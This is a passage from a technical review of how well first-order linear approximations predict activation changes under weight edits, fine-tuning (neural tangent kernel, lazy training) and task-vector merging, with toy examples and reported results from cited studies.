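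Dividing the second derivative along the edit's direction by the first derivative along that direction gives a more informative number than the bound. For a small edit, the relative error is approximately half this ratio times the edit's strength. For the toy neuron at w = 3, the ratio is 2/6, so an edit of 0.1 should have a relative error of 1.7%, and it does. Kunda and colleagues use such a ratio, computed on hidden activations, as a penalty when they combine weight changes. But they judge the results by how the steered models behave, so their scores don't measure how large the ratio typically is.

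### Testing the range by moving the weights both ways

To find the linear range by experiment, one can apply an edit and then its exact opposite. Piontkovskaia and Nikolenko do this with the loss L. They draw a random direction δ, scale it by σ and compute

F₁ = ½[L(θ + σδ) − L(θ − σδ)]

F₂ = ½[L(θ + σδ) + L(θ − σδ) − 2L(θ)]

The linear effect has opposite signs for the two edits, so it remains in F₁ and cancels in F₂. The effect of curvature has the same sign for both, so it remains only in F₂. For the toy neuron with edits of 0.1 and −0.1, F₁ = 0.6 and F₂ = 0.01, which are the predicted change and the error from before.

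On Qwen2.5-0.5B, a small language model, the linear part dominated at around σ = 10⁻⁴. Above that scale, curvature dominated, and random edits in every direction made the loss worse. The linear range also depended on the task. On BoolQ (yes/no questions about a passage) and HellaSwag (choosing the likeliest continuation of a text), many directions were close to linear over a sizeable range of scales. On ARC-Easy (school science questions), downward curvature dominated at every scale tested. Since the curvature term F₂ shrinks faster than the linear term F₁ as σ falls, the linear part should eventually dominate on ARC-Easy too, unless the slope is zero. Its linear range, if there is one, probably lies below the scales tested.

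A small F₂ is necessary for linearity but not sufficient. For tanh around zero, F₂ is exactly zero at every scale because tanh is an odd function, yet tanh(2) is 0.96 while the linear prediction is 2. We can detect this nonlinearity by also checking whether doubling σ doubles F₁.

The bigger limitation is that the loss can curve even when the hidden activations don't. Suppose h = w and the loss is (h − 1)². At w = 1.01, moving w by 0.1 in both directions gives a linear part F₁ = 0.002 and a curvature part F₂ = 0.01, which is five times as large even though the linear formula for h is exact. Training pushes a model towards points where the slope of the loss is small, so this is probably common. The value of 10⁻⁴ for Qwen2.5-0.5B therefore describes the loss, and the activations may stay linear well beyond it. The activations can also curve when the loss doesn't, since errors in different entries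 of an activation can cancel in the loss.

### Tests on logits

Chang, Mucsányi and Oh (2026), in *Dynamics Reveals Structure*, tested the approximation on logits, which are closer to the hidden activations than the loss is. They used 100 factual prompts with Qwen3-4B-Instruct. For each prompt, they computed the gradient of the correct answer's logit with respect to the weights of layer 10, moved those weights a set distance along it, and compared the logit's actual rise with the predicted rise. They then fitted a straight line to the results from all the prompts. The line's slope would be 1 if the predictions were right on average, and R² is the share of the variation that the line explains.

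| Length of the edit | Slope | R² |
|---|---|---|
| 0.00001 | 0.97 | above 0.99 |
| 0.0001 | 1.00 | above 0.99 |
| 0.001 | 0.99 | above 0.99 |
| 0.01 | 0.89 | 0.98 |
| 0.1 | 0.21 | 0.19 |

At a length of 0.01 the formula overestimates the effect somewhat but still ranks the prompts well. At 0.1 it is close to useless. This is good evidence that the linear range is large enough to be useful in practice, but it covers only one layer, one model and one direction per prompt.

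Dufour and colleagues added random noise to all the weights of OLMo-3-7B-Instruct and tested it on a task that asks for an arithmetic expression with a given result. Among the positions where the noise changed the model's top-ranked token, they measured how often the linear prediction for the logits produced the same change. The prediction did so in 97.5% of cases when the noise had a standard deviation of 0.00025 per weight, and in 89.7% at 0.001, the scale they used in their other experiments. The figure fell to 75.9% at 0.002, 47.2% at 0.004 and 25.3% at 0.006. This measure doesn't count cases where the linear prediction changes the top token but the real edit doesn't, or errors in the logits that are too small to affect the ranking.

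The two sets of sizes look similar, but one measures the change in each weight and the other measures the total length of the edit. Noise of 0.001 in each of 7 billion weights has a total length of about 84, which is 8,400 times the length at which Chang and colleagues still got good predictions. To first order, only the part of an edit that lies along a logit's gradient changes that logit. Piontkovskaia and Nikolenko prove that, for random noise, the typical length of this part equals the noise per weight, however many weights there are. For the same gradient, noise of 0.001 per weight therefore moves the logit about as much, to first order, as a gradient edit of length 0.001. The rest of the noise has no first-order effect on the logit but still adds curvature, which may be why the approximation fails at a smaller first-order effect for random noise than for gradient edits. This comparison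 is rough because the models and measures differ, but it does show that neither total length nor change per weight reliably indicates whether the approximation will hold across different kinds of edit.

Larger models don't seem to need smaller edits for the approximation to hold. *Efficient Estimation of Kernel Surrogate Models for Task Attribution* (2026) reports first-order errors around the pretrained weights for four models on two tasks. The errors range from 0.0065 to 0.018 for the models with 7 and 8 billion parameters, and from 0.0007 to 0.0015 for those with 13 and 34 billion. These errors are for the models' outputs rather than their hidden activations. The models also come from different families, so size may not be the cause of the difference.

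### The same test for hidden activations

The two-sided test carries over to activations by replacing the loss with h_ℓ:

A₁ = ½[h_ℓ(x; θ + σδ) − h_ℓ(x; θ − σδ)]

A₂ = ½[h_ℓ(x; θ + σδ) + h_ℓ(x; θ − σδ) − 2h_ℓ(x; θ)]

Both are now vectors, and the ratio ‖A₂‖/‖A₁‖ shows how much curvature there is. Forward-mode differentiation allows a stricter test, because it supplies the predicted shift itself. The relative remainder of an edit Δθ is then

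ρ = ‖h_ℓ(x; θ + Δθ) − h_ℓ(x; θ) − J_ℓ(x) Δθ‖ / ‖J_ℓ(x) Δθ‖

One would compute ρ for many inputs, token positions and layers, and plot the median against the size of the edit. The median is safer than the mean because a few inputs with almost no predicted shift can dominate the mean of these ratios.

Another check takes less compute and needs no derivatives. It compares the change from the full edit with twice the change from half the edit. The two are equal if the response is linear. If the remainder grows with the square of the edit, they differ by half the remainder. With the toy neuron and an edit of 1, half the edit changes h by 3.25, which doubles to 6.5. The full edit changes h by 7, so the difference is 0.5, half the true remainder of 1.

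### How far single fact edits move the activations

Ren and colleagues come closest to the case that matters for fact editing. They changed one fact in a model and measured how far the hidden activations moved on 100,000 inputs, using up to five editing methods. ROME changes the output matrix of a single MLP, not of several as MEMIT does. AlphaEdit adds a constraint to limit side effects, MEND trains a second network to produce the edit, and WISE puts new facts in additional parameters. The activations come from the output of each layer's MLP, before the layer adds it to the residual stream. For Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, Ren and colleagues report these mean lengths of the change:

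| Method | Layer 5 | Layer 10 | Layer 20 | Layer 30 | Layer 31 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROME | 1.28 | 1.79 | 2.71 | 9.00 | 0.53 |
| MEMIT | 1.24 | 1.79 | 2.71 | 9.00 | 0.03 |
| AlphaEdit | 1.24 | 1.79 | 2.71 | 9.00 | 0.05 |
| MEND | – | – | – | 0.36 | 0.75 |
| WISE | – | – | – | 0.07 | 0.20 |

Some activation shifts were far larger than the mean. WISE moved the activation at layer 31 by 0.20 on average, but by 70.9 on one input. For ROME, MEMIT and AlphaEdit, the mean shifts between layers 5 and 30 ranged from about 1.2 to 7.2 in DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B and from 2.1 to 9.8 in Llama-2-13B.

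The results varied much more for T5-3B, an older model with a separate encoder and decoder, on which Ren and colleagues tested only MEND. The mean change was 0.16 at one matrix in the encoder and 3,760 at the output of the last decoder MLP. They conclude that single edits are small enough for first-order analysis in most edited layers of the other three models, but that T5 shows the limits of this assumption.

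Whether a change is small depends on the usual size of the activations. Relative to the variation the paper reports, the Llama edit is larger than the T5 edit, although its absolute change is much smaller. At layer 5 of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the typical variation between inputs is about 0.6 along the direction where they vary most, and the mean change of 1.24 is about twice that. At the output of T5's last decoder MLP, the corresponding variation is about 26,000, so the change of 3,760 is about a seventh of it.

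It is also odd that ROME, MEMIT and AlphaEdit give the same means to two decimal places at layers 10 to 30. In Llama-2-13B, WISE has a mean of only 0.05 at layer 27 but 9.37 at layer 30, the same as ROME. Different edits shouldn't have such similar effects, so part of the measured change may come from some other difference between the runs of the original and edited models. If so, the true effects of the edits are smaller than the tables suggest.

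The size of a change would not show whether it is linear, even with perfect measurements. At the layer that ROME edits, the formula is exact, so even a huge change has no remainder. A change can also be small because the response is nonlinear, as with the larger edit in the tanh example. Ren and colleagues did not measure the remainder, but running each model once more with half the edit would give an estimate of it for the same 100,000 inputs.

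## Do the weight changes made by fine-tuning stay within the linear range?

Fine-tuning usually takes hundreds or thousands of small steps, so the total weight change can be far outside the linear range even when each step is well inside it. On some classification tasks, a model linearised at the starting weights reproduces most of fine-tuning's effect on the outputs, but on others it misses much of the improvement. Researchers have tested whether fine-tuning stays within the linear range using outputs, kernels and gradients, but apparently they have not yet measured how much of the change in hidden activations the linear approximation misses.

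### The neural tangent kernel

Suppose a model has a single output f(x; θ) and takes one gradient step on a training example x′. The step changes the weights by −ηχ∇f(x′). Here η is the learning rate, χ is the derivative of the loss with respect to the output, and ∇f(x′) lists the derivatives of the output with respect to the weights. By the first-order formula, the output for another input x changes by about

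−ηχ K(x, x′), where K(x, x′) = ∇f(x) · ∇f(x′)

K is the neural tangent kernel, which Jacot, Gabriel and Hongler introduced in 2018. It determines how much training on x′ changes the output for x. For the toy neuron h = (wx)² at w = 3, the derivative of h with respect to w is 6 for x = 1 and 24 for x = 2, so the kernel between these inputs is 6 × 24 = 144. If we take one gradient step on x = 1 towards a target of 10, with the loss ½(h − 10)² and a learning rate of 0.001, the kernel predicts that h will rise by 0.144 for x = 2. The true rise is 0.1441.

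For a hidden activation, the corresponding kernel is J_ℓ(x) J_ℓ(x′)ᵀ, a matrix with one row and one column per activation entry. Researchers mostly study the kernel for the model's outputs.

If the kernel stays constant during training, kernel regression can give the trained network's outputs without training the network. It predicts the output for a new input as a weighted sum of the kernel values between that input and each training example.

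### Why very wide networks behave linearly

Take a network with one hidden layer of n neurons and the output

f(x) = (1/√n) Σ_i a_i φ(w_i · x)

where every a_i is fixed at 1 or −1. With 10,000 neurons, each activation enters the output with a weight of 0.01. To raise the output by 1, training only has to move every activation by about 0.01 in the right direction, because 10,000 × 0.01 × 0.01 = 1. The curvature of φ adds an error of about ½φ″ × 0.01² to each activation. Even if none of these errors cancel, they change the output by only about 0.005 when φ″ is around 1. With a million neurons, the error is at most about 0.0005. *Free Dynamics of Feature Learning Processes* (2022) gives the same scaling for the weights, which move by amounts proportional to 1/√n.

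The calculation also shows why hidden features barely move. If a typical activation is around 1, a change of 0.01 is 1% of it, and this percentage goes to zero as the network gets wider. The output still changes because many tiny changes add up. In the wide-network limit, the first-order approximation of the activation shift is very accurate, but the shift itself is close to zero.

According to *Curvature-Guided LoRA* (Zheng and Proutiere, 2026), Jacot and colleagues and then Jaehoon Lee and colleagues (2019) showed that the linear approximation holds throughout training for infinitely wide networks. Their result assumes squared loss and random starting weights.

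Width alone does not keep a network in the linear range. With a factor of 1/n instead of 1/√n, every activation would have to move by about 1, and the curvature of φ would matter at any width. *Six Lectures on Linearized Neural Networks* notes that wide networks of this kind exist and can outperform the ones that stay linear. It calls the linear regime "lazy training", a term it takes from *On Lazy Training in Differentiable Programming* (Chizat, Oyallon and Bach, 2018).

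A small model can be lazy too, if its output is very sensitive to its activations. The linear formula has an error of 2.7% when the toy neuron's activation rises by 1. If the output were 100 times the activation, raising the output by 1 would require raising the activation by only 0.01, and the error would be 0.03%.

### Fine-tuning starts from learned features

One objection is that real networks learn features, and much of their success seems to depend on this. *Lazy vs hasty* (2022) notes that the kernel of a network trained outside the lazy regime changes during training and specialises to the task. According to *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (2026), predictions based on linearised networks often overestimate how much data a real network needs.

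This is a strong objection to using the theory for training from scratch, where the starting features are random. Fine-tuning starts from features that pretraining has produced, and may only need to change slightly how the model uses them. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* itself cites evidence that language models are close to the linear regime during fine-tuning.

Malladi, Wettig and colleagues (2022) formalize this reply in *A Kernel-Based View of Language Model Fine-Tuning*. They prove that, in the infinite-width limit, each training step changes the output by about the amount its current gradient predicts, and that this gradient stays close to its value before fine-tuning. The proof assumes that wider pretrained models get ever closer to solving the task before any fine-tuning. This is a strong assumption, since it leaves less to learn as the model grows. *A Theoretical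 Framework for LLM Fine-tuning Using Early Stopping for Non-random Initialization* (2026) also proves that the kernel stays stable for sufficiently wide networks that include pretrained transformer decoders.

### How well linearised models predict fine-tuning

Malladi and colleagues tested the idea on RoBERTa-base, a model with 125 million parameters that fills in missing words. They used 14 classification tasks, with 16 or 64 training examples per class. To classify sentiment, for example, they added "It was" and a blank to the text and compared the model's scores for "great" and "terrible" for the blank.

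Kernel regression came close to fine-tuning on 12 of the 14 tasks. With 64 examples per class, it reached 89.2% accuracy on SST-2, a sentiment task, compared with 89.7% for fine-tuning. But on TREC, which involves classifying questions by type, it reached 77.8%, compared with 93.2% for fine-tuning.

However, kernel regression computes its own solution, so its success doesn't show that fine-tuning stayed linear. Malladi and colleagues tested this more directly by putting the actual fine-tuned weights into the first-order formula. They counted a task as linear if the formula recovered at least half of the improvement from fine-tuning. They also required the kernel's entries to change by less than 2.0 on average, relative to their starting values. Eight tasks consistently met all the criteria. These hand-chosen thresholds are loose. A task could pass even if the formula missed almost half the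 improvement and many kernel entries nearly tripled.

They attribute most of the failures to poor prompts. The TREC prompt was just a colon, which gives the model little information about the task. Prompting does seem to matter. When they trained a new classifier on top of the model instead of using a prompt, kernel regression fell up to 16 percentage points behind fine-tuning on tasks where the gap had been only 3 points. But tasks about whether one sentence follows from another don't fit the explanation well. Kernel regression did badly on MNLI and SNLI, even though the pretrained model was already much better than chance on them, and did well on QNLI and RTE, where the pretrained model was close to chance.

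The learning rate also matters. On AG News, where the task is to classify news stories by topic, kernel regression worked but fine-tuning with Adam, a common training algorithm, left the linear regime. Malladi and colleagues suggest that a very small learning rate would have kept fine-tuning within it, but they had chosen the rate that gave the best accuracy.

Image models show a similar pattern. *The Physics of Data and Tasks* (2025) compares ordinary fine-tuning of CLIP models with two linearised versions. The first is trained directly in linearised form, and the second is made by putting the weights from ordinary fine-tuning into the first-order formula. Ordinary fine-tuning was always the most accurate, but its lead shrank as the models got larger.

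### Keeping the weights close to the start

If fine-tuning doesn't stay near its starting point by itself, one can force it to. *Linearization Explains Fine-Tuning in Large Language Models* (Rahimi Afzal, Esmaeilbeig and colleagues, 2026) adds a penalty of (λ/2)‖θ − θ₀‖² to the training loss, where θ₀ stands for the pretrained weights. For squared loss, the paper proves that after training time t the distance moved is at most

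‖θ_t − θ₀‖ ≤ 2 Lip(f) ‖f(X; θ₀) − Y‖ (1 − e^{−λt})/λ

Here Lip(f) is the most the outputs can change per unit of distance in weight space, and ‖f(X; θ₀) − Y‖ is the model's initial error on the training data. The last factor never exceeds 1/λ when there is a penalty, but without one it equals t, so the limit grows with t.

A second theorem limits the difference between the outputs of the fine-tuned model and those of a linearised model:

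‖f(X; θ_t) − f̄(X; θ̄_t)‖ ≤ b (t − (1 − e^{−λt})/λ)

The bar marks the linearised model, and b depends on λ, the initial error, Lip(f) and how fast the gradients can change. For very small λ the bound grows with t², and for larger λ it eventually grows in proportion to t. It never levels off, even though the weights stay within a fixed distance. One reason is that the proof applies the penalty only to the real model, so the two models are trained on different objectives. The theorem also compares two separately trained models rather than measuring the remainder for one weight edit.

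Rahimi Afzal and colleagues tested the match on RoBERTa-base with LoRA, using SST-2 and CoLA, where the task is to judge whether a sentence is grammatical. They measured the difference between the two models' predictions with KL divergence, which is zero when the predictions are identical.

| λ | CoLA: distance moved | CoLA: KL | CoLA: accuracy | SST-2: distance moved | SST-2: KL | SST-2: accuracy |
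|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.28 | 0.11 | 74.6% | 0.29 | 0.32 | 89.3% |
| 10 | 0.35 | 0.14 | 79.6% | 0.34 | 0.43 | 91.2% |
| 1 | 0.61 | 0.18 | 80.2% | 0.52 | 0.55 | 92.8% |
| 0.1 | 0.82 | 0.16 | 80.2% | 1.59 | 0.58 | 92.4% |
| 0 | 0.96 | 0.21 | 79.7% | 2.52 | 0.54 | 91.6% |

A stronger penalty generally improves the match, and up to λ = 10 it has little effect on accuracy. But the match on SST-2 is poor at every penalty strength. For a two-way choice, a KL divergence of 0.54 is roughly what results when one model gives an answer a probability of 90% and the other gives it about 40%. On SST-2, removing the last bit of penalty let the weights move much further, yet the two models' predictions became slightly more similar, so how far the weights move doesn't fully explain the mismatch.

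Some of the mismatch may come from LoRA and not from the network. LoRA writes the change to a weight matrix as the product of two smaller matrices, B and A, and trains those. The linearised model is linear in B and A, so it leaves out the term ΔB ΔA. Leaving it out would cause an error even if the network responded linearly to changes in the full weight matrix.

The paper also uses the starting kernel's condition number to predict which tasks will go well. This is the ratio of the kernel's largest eigenvalue to its smallest, after adding a small constant to both. A high value means that the model learns some patterns in the training data much faster than others. Across four tasks, a lower condition number went with higher accuracy for three of the four sets of RoBERTa weights tested. This is weak evidence, because the tasks differ in many other ways. The condition number was much less useful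 within one task. On CoLA, training the key matrices instead of the query and value matrices in the same three layers cut it from 7,503 to 2,320, but accuracy stayed at about 73%.

### The kernel's direction in larger models

Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Mining Useful General Data for Low-Resource Domain Adaptation*, measured how the kernel for outputs changes during fine-tuning in models with up to 8 billion parameters. They treated the kernel matrix for a fixed set of examples as one long vector and computed its cosine similarity with the matrix from before fine-tuning, which ignores changes in the kernel's overall size. The vector's direction stayed nearly constant, although the kernel itself changed.

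Llama3-8B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B were each fine-tuned with LoRA on financial, medical, legal and psychological tasks. After ten epochs (passes through the training data), the average similarity was above 0.99 in seven of the eight cases and 0.979 for Qwen3-8B on medical questions. Fine-tuning all the weights gave similarities of at least 0.985 for four models on the financial task. In a 50-epoch test with Llama, the similarity stayed above 0.997 at reasonable learning rates, but training broke down completely at a very high one.

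Even cosines this close to 1 allow a sizable error. Wang and colleagues prove that, at such values, training follows the starting kernel apart from a time-varying speed and an error term. Their upper bound on the error is about 14% of the product of the kernel's size and the loss gradient's size for a cosine of 0.99, and about 4.5% for 0.999.

The cosine can also stay high when the kernel changes in a way that matters. Suppose the kernel for two examples has 10 on the diagonal and 9 off it, and fine-tuning raises the 9s to 9.9. The cosine between the two matrices is 0.999. But how fast the model learns to tell the examples apart depends on the difference between the diagonal and off-diagonal entries, which has fallen from 1 to 0.1. The cosine could be just as uninformative for a real kernel if most of that kernel is common to all examples.

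Wang and colleagues offer a second piece of evidence, that kernel regression reached at least 90% of Llama's fine-tuned accuracy in three domains. The unmodified model would have passed this test as well:

| Domain | Before fine-tuning | Fine-tuned | Kernel regression |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial | 72.5% | 77.3% | 71.6% |
| Legal | 58.9% | 52.4% | 54.5% |
| Psychological | 78.8% | 85.1% | 88.4% |

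In the financial domain, kernel regression did slightly worse than the model did before fine-tuning. In the legal domain, fine-tuning had made the model worse, so matching the fine-tuned model's accuracy shows very little.

### Task gradients turn during training

Piontkovskaia and Nikolenko found much more movement in weight-space gradients. They trained a small transformer of about 500,000 parameters on four tasks involving digits, such as copying and sorting. They then trained it on one task until it had forgotten another, and retrained it on the original mixture for up to 100 steps. At each stage, they computed the subspace spanned by the few directions that account for most of the variation in a task's gradients. Its overlap with the starting subspace, which would be 1 if nothing changed, fell to between 0.12 and 0.17 over 100 steps. This is still far more than the overlap between random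 subspaces.

Training that stayed inside the starting subspace also recovered less accuracy on the forgotten task, reaching 10% compared with 30% for ordinary training.

They repeated the experiment with LoRA on GPT-2 and its smaller version DistilGPT-2. The task subspace at the start of retraining contained only about 15% of the squared length of the recovery displacement, which is the total weight change made by retraining. The subspace spanned by the first ten of the 50 retraining steps contained about 77%, though this comparison favours the ten steps because they are part of the displacement. The other 85% seems to have mattered little for performance in these models, since training inside the task subspace improved accuracy by 5.2 percentage points, almost as much as the 6.0 points from unrestricted training. Piontkovskaia and Nikolenko caution against drawing geometric conclusions from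 that test, because restricting training to a subspace also changes the path it takes.

Turning gradients don't prove that the activations respond nonlinearly. Take two activations, h₁ = 3w₁ and h₂ = w₂, which are exactly linear in the weights. Let the loss be ½(h₁² + h₂²), start at w = (1, 1) and use a learning rate of 0.1:

| Step | Weights | Gradient | Angle of the gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
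| 0 | (1, 1) | (9, 1) | 6° |
| 1 | (0.1, 0.9) | (0.9, 0.9) | 45° |
| 2 | (0.01, 0.81) | (0.09, 0.81) | 84° |

The gradient turns by almost 80 degrees in two steps, even though the weight Jacobian never changes and the linear formula has no error. Training quickly corrects the first activation, after which the gradient mostly reflects the remaining error. Piontkovskaia and Nikolenko prove this more generally for a loss with constant curvature. If H is the matrix of the loss's second derivatives, each step multiplies the gradient by I − ηH, which turns the gradient unless it is an eigenvector of H.

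A path can also turn because the Jacobian changes. Each step can then be nearly linear even though the whole path is not. Suppose the toy neuron moves from w = 3 to w = 4 in ten steps of 0.1. Recomputing the slope before each step gives a total predicted change of 6.9, close to the true change of 7, while using the starting slope throughout gives 6. Piontkovskaia and Nikolenko tracked gradients of the loss, not the Jacobian of the activations, so the overlap of 0.12 to 0.17 could come from either cause or both.

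The Jacobian can change even when the kernel is stable. The kernel contains only the dot products between gradients, which stay the same if all the gradients rotate together. Suppose two inputs have the gradients (1, 0) and (0, 1), and both turn by 90 degrees to become (0, 1) and (−1, 0). The kernel is unchanged, but the weight edit (0, 1), which at first moved only the second input's output, now moves only the first's. The near-constant kernels that Wang and colleagues found are therefore compatible with a large drift in weight space.

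So a stable kernel may be enough to predict the outputs that gradient descent will reach, but it doesn't guarantee that J_ℓ(x) Δθ, computed at the starting weights, gives the change in hidden activations. When that formula fails for a whole fine-tuning run, one can instead estimate the change from saved checkpoints by computing the shift from each checkpoint to the next with a fresh Jacobian and adding up the shifts, as with the ten steps of the toy neuron.

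## When do activation changes add up as weight changes are added or averaged?

People often combine several weight edits, such as by adding the weight changes from separate fine-tuning runs. If activations were linear in the weights, the combined edit would shift activations by the sum of the separate shifts, and averaging two models' weights would average their activations. Averaging seems to come fairly close to this for models fine-tuned from the same pretrained weights. Adding many edits at full strength usually does not work. In one test with eight tasks, it left an image model less accurate than before any fine-tuning. Newer training methods produce edits that combine much better, but most of the evidence for them is about accuracy, not hidden activations.

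### Task vectors and the cross term

A task vector is the difference between a model's fine-tuned weights and its pretrained weights, τ = θ_t − θ₀. *Editing Models with Task Arithmetic* (2022) introduced the practice of adding and subtracting such vectors. To get one model for several tasks, one adds their task vectors to the pretrained weights:

θ₀ + α(τ₁ + τ₂ + … + τ_T)

The strength α is a single number, which people usually tune on validation data. With two task vectors and α = 0.5, the result is the average of the two fine-tuned models' weights. (Subtracting a task vector makes the model worse at that task, which is one way to make it forget.)

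By the first-order formula, two task vectors shift a hidden activation by J_ℓτ₁ + J_ℓτ₂. The true shift also contains a cross term, the same interaction that Khemais isolated for edits in two layers:

C = h(θ₀ + τ₁ + τ₂) − h(θ₀ + τ₁) − h(θ₀ + τ₂) + h(θ₀)

For the toy neuron h = (wx)² at w = 3 and x = 1, separate edits of 0.1 and 0.2 to w raise h by 0.61 and 1.24, which sum to 1.85. The combined edit of 0.3 raises h by 1.89, and the difference of 0.04 is the cross term.

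Additivity is a weaker requirement than linearity, because the change in activation from making one edit alone already includes any curvature along that edit. For example, the activation h = w₁² + w₂² is nonlinear in both weights, but the change in h from editing both always equals the sum of the changes from editing each alone.

Two task vectors usually change the same matrices. Suppose they change a matrix W by A and B, and their changes to earlier layers shift its input x by a and b. The product (W + A + B)(x + a + b) then has two terms that involve both edits, Ab and Ba.

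When the edits are small, cross terms shrink with the square of α, like the formula's other errors. Averaging two models (α = 1/2) therefore produces about a quarter of the cross term that adding their full task vectors does. With eight task vectors, 28 pairs can interact.

### Averaging weights and averaging activations

Zhou, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *Going Beyond Linear Mode Connectivity*, tested the prediction about averages on hidden activations. They started from pairs of networks with linear mode connectivity, which means that the error rate stays nearly constant along the straight line between their weights. They found that these pairs usually also have a stronger property, layerwise linear feature connectivity. At every layer, and for every α between 0 and 1,

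c h_ℓ(αθ_A + (1−α)θ_B) = αh_ℓ(θ_A) + (1−α)h_ℓ(θ_B)

for some positive number c. The activations of the averaged network thus point in the same direction as the average of the activations, though their length may differ.

The networks were image classifiers, namely a simple MLP, VGG-16, ResNet-20 and ResNet-50. Some pairs came from training one network briefly, copying it, and training the two copies on the same data in different random orders. Others came from training two networks independently and then reordering the neurons of one to match the other. For each test image, Zhou and colleagues computed the cosine similarity between the two sides of the equation. It was close to 1 in nearly all layers, even though the two networks' activations clearly differed. The match was much worse for independently trained networks without reordering.

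They offer two conditions as an explanation. One is that ReLU acts almost linearly on the pair, which is true for any neuron whose pre-activation has the same sign in both networks. If the pre-activations are 2 and −2, however, ReLU of their average is 0, while the average of their ReLUs is 1. The other condition, commutativity, concerns the matrix multiplications. If x_A and x_B are the inputs to a layer in the two networks, the average of the outputs differs from the output of the averaged network by

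α(1−α)(W_A − W_B)(x_A − x_B)

provided that the averaged network receives the average input. With W_A = 2, x_A = 3, W_B = 4 and x_B = 5, the outputs are 6 and 20, which average 13. Averaging the weights and the inputs first gives 3 × 4 = 12. Commutativity requires this difference to be zero. In the trained pairs it was close to zero, although neither the weight difference nor the input difference was. Zhou and colleagues prove that the two conditions together imply the property for ReLU networks, with c = 1. This explains how the property passes from layer to layer, but not why training produces weight differences that nearly cancel the input differences.

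### Models fine-tuned on different tasks

Task arithmetic combines models trained on different tasks, so the models may have different error rates on any given task. In *On the Emergence of Cross-Task Linearity in Pretraining-Finetuning Paradigm*, Zhou, Chen and colleagues (2024) found that averaging the weights of such models still gives activations close to the average of the models' own activations, if the models were fine-tuned from the same pretrained weights. The lengths match too, so c is about 1. They call this cross-task linearity and report it for small image networks, vision transformers and T5. They did not test large language models.

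One of their tests is very close to the two-sided test for hidden activations. They made two edited models, one by adding 0.4 times a task vector to the pretrained weights and the other by subtracting the same amount, then compared the average of the two models' activations with the original activation. The difference is the curvature term A₂. The average and the original had a cosine similarity close to 1, while the activations of the two edited models were less similar to each other.

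These results may look better than they are, because 1 minus the cosine grows with the square of the angle. Suppose the original activation is (10, 0.5) and the two edits change it to (10, 1) and (10, −1), which average to (10, 0). Then 1 minus the cosine is 0.00125 between the original activation and the average, and 0.0198, about 16 times as much, between the two edited activations. The match would look nearly perfect even though the curvature term is half as long as the linear term (0.5 versus 1). The ratio of these lengths would be more informative.

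Pretraining seems to matter a lot. In ResNet-18, more epochs of pretraining brought the activations closer to exact averaging, while more epochs of fine-tuning made little difference. It also helped if the fine-tuning data resembled the pretraining data, but not if the two fine-tuning tasks resembled each other. Zhou and colleagues give a bound for a function f with a single output:

|f(αθ_i + (1−α)θ_j) − αf(θ_i) − (1−α)f(θ_j)| ≤ ½α(1−α) λ_max ‖θ_i − θ_j‖² + higher-order terms

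Here λ_max is an upper limit on the curvature. Averaging the weights of models should therefore give nearly the average of their activations if the models lie close together in a region where the function is nearly linear. For the toy neuron at w = 3 and w = 4, the average of the activations is 12.5 and the activation at w = 3.5 is 12.25. The difference of 0.25 equals the bound.

### A straight line between two models is not a tangent

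These results do not show that the first-order formula is accurate at the pretrained weights. Averaging tests take the activations of two trained models and check whether the activations between them lie on a straight line, whereas the first-order formula predicts activations at other weights from the derivative at a single point.

Averaging two models' weights can average their activations exactly even when the linear approximation around the pretrained weights is wrong. Suppose an activation is h = w₁² + w₂, the pretrained weights (w₁, w₂) are (0, 0), and two fine-tuned models have weights (1, 1) and (1, −1). Their activations are 2 and 0, and the model with the averaged weights (1, 0) has an activation of 1, which is their average. But the slope with respect to w₁ is zero at the pretrained weights, so the linear approximation predicts 1 and −1 for the two models and 0 for the averaged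 one, which is too low by 1 each time. Averaging still works because both models have the same w₁, and h is linear in w₂.

Conversely, if the first-order formula has an error of at most ε at both models and everywhere between them, averaging has an error of at most 2ε.

Ortiz-Jimenez, Favero and Frossard (2023), in *Task Arithmetic in the Tangent Space*, fine-tuned CLIP vision transformers on eight image classification tasks. When they added all eight task vectors to ViT-B/32, the smallest model, average accuracy was 71.4% with the real network and 57.1% with the first-order formula, using the best α for each. Zhou and colleagues present cross-task linearity as a looser kind of linearity that is compatible with this result. They measured activations rather than accuracy, so the comparison is indirect.

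### Weight disentanglement

Even perfect additivity would not make a merged model good at every task. If the task vector for satellite photos also shifts the activations for cars, adding it can ruin the car classifier, however exactly the shifts add. Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues therefore define a different property, weight disentanglement. The model's output f must split into separate parts:

f(x; θ₀ + Σ_t α_tτ_t) = g₀(x) + Σ_t g_t(x; α_tτ_t)

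Each g_t must be zero for inputs outside task t, and g₀ must be zero for inputs from any of the tasks. On an image of a car, the merged model then gives exactly the same output as the model with only the car task vector. None of the parts has to be linear in the weights.

The paper measures departures from this ideal by counting how often the merged model and the single-task model predict different classes. For pretrained CLIP models, disagreement was low near the pretrained weights and rose when the weight changes were added at strengths above 1. Linearised versions of the same models had low disagreement over a larger range of strengths.

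In a linearised model, the shifts from different task vectors add exactly, but the combined model can still perform poorly. When Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues fine-tuned linearised ViT-B/32 models from random weights, average accuracy was 27.8% on single tasks and only 3.8% after adding the task vectors, which is about chance level. Pretraining apparently gives the weights some separation between tasks that linearisation cannot provide.

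### Fine-tuning in the tangent space

For pretrained models, linearisation does help, provided that training takes it into account. Instead of fine-tuning the ordinary network and linearising it afterwards, Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues trained the linearised model itself, which amounts to fine-tuning in the tangent space. This made the linearised models almost as accurate on single tasks as ordinary ones in most cases, and better after merging:

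| Model | Before fine-tuning | Ordinary task vectors | Tangent-space task vectors |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/32 | 48.4% | 71.4% | 76.5% |
| ViT-B/16 | 55.2% | 75.5% | 81.3% |
| ViT-L/14 | 64.4% | 85.1% | 88.5% |

The advantage was smallest for the largest model. It reversed for a vision transformer pretrained on labelled ImageNet photos, where the merged linearised model reached 41.8% accuracy and the merged ordinary one 54.9%. The linearised model retained a larger share of its single-task accuracy in that test, but its single-task accuracy was lower.

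The main drawback is that the merged model has to stay linearised when people use it, because its task vectors are fitted to the linearised version. Each prediction then needs a Jacobian-vector product, which makes it two to three times slower. Training also takes roughly twice the memory.

### Penalising drift without the other tasks' data

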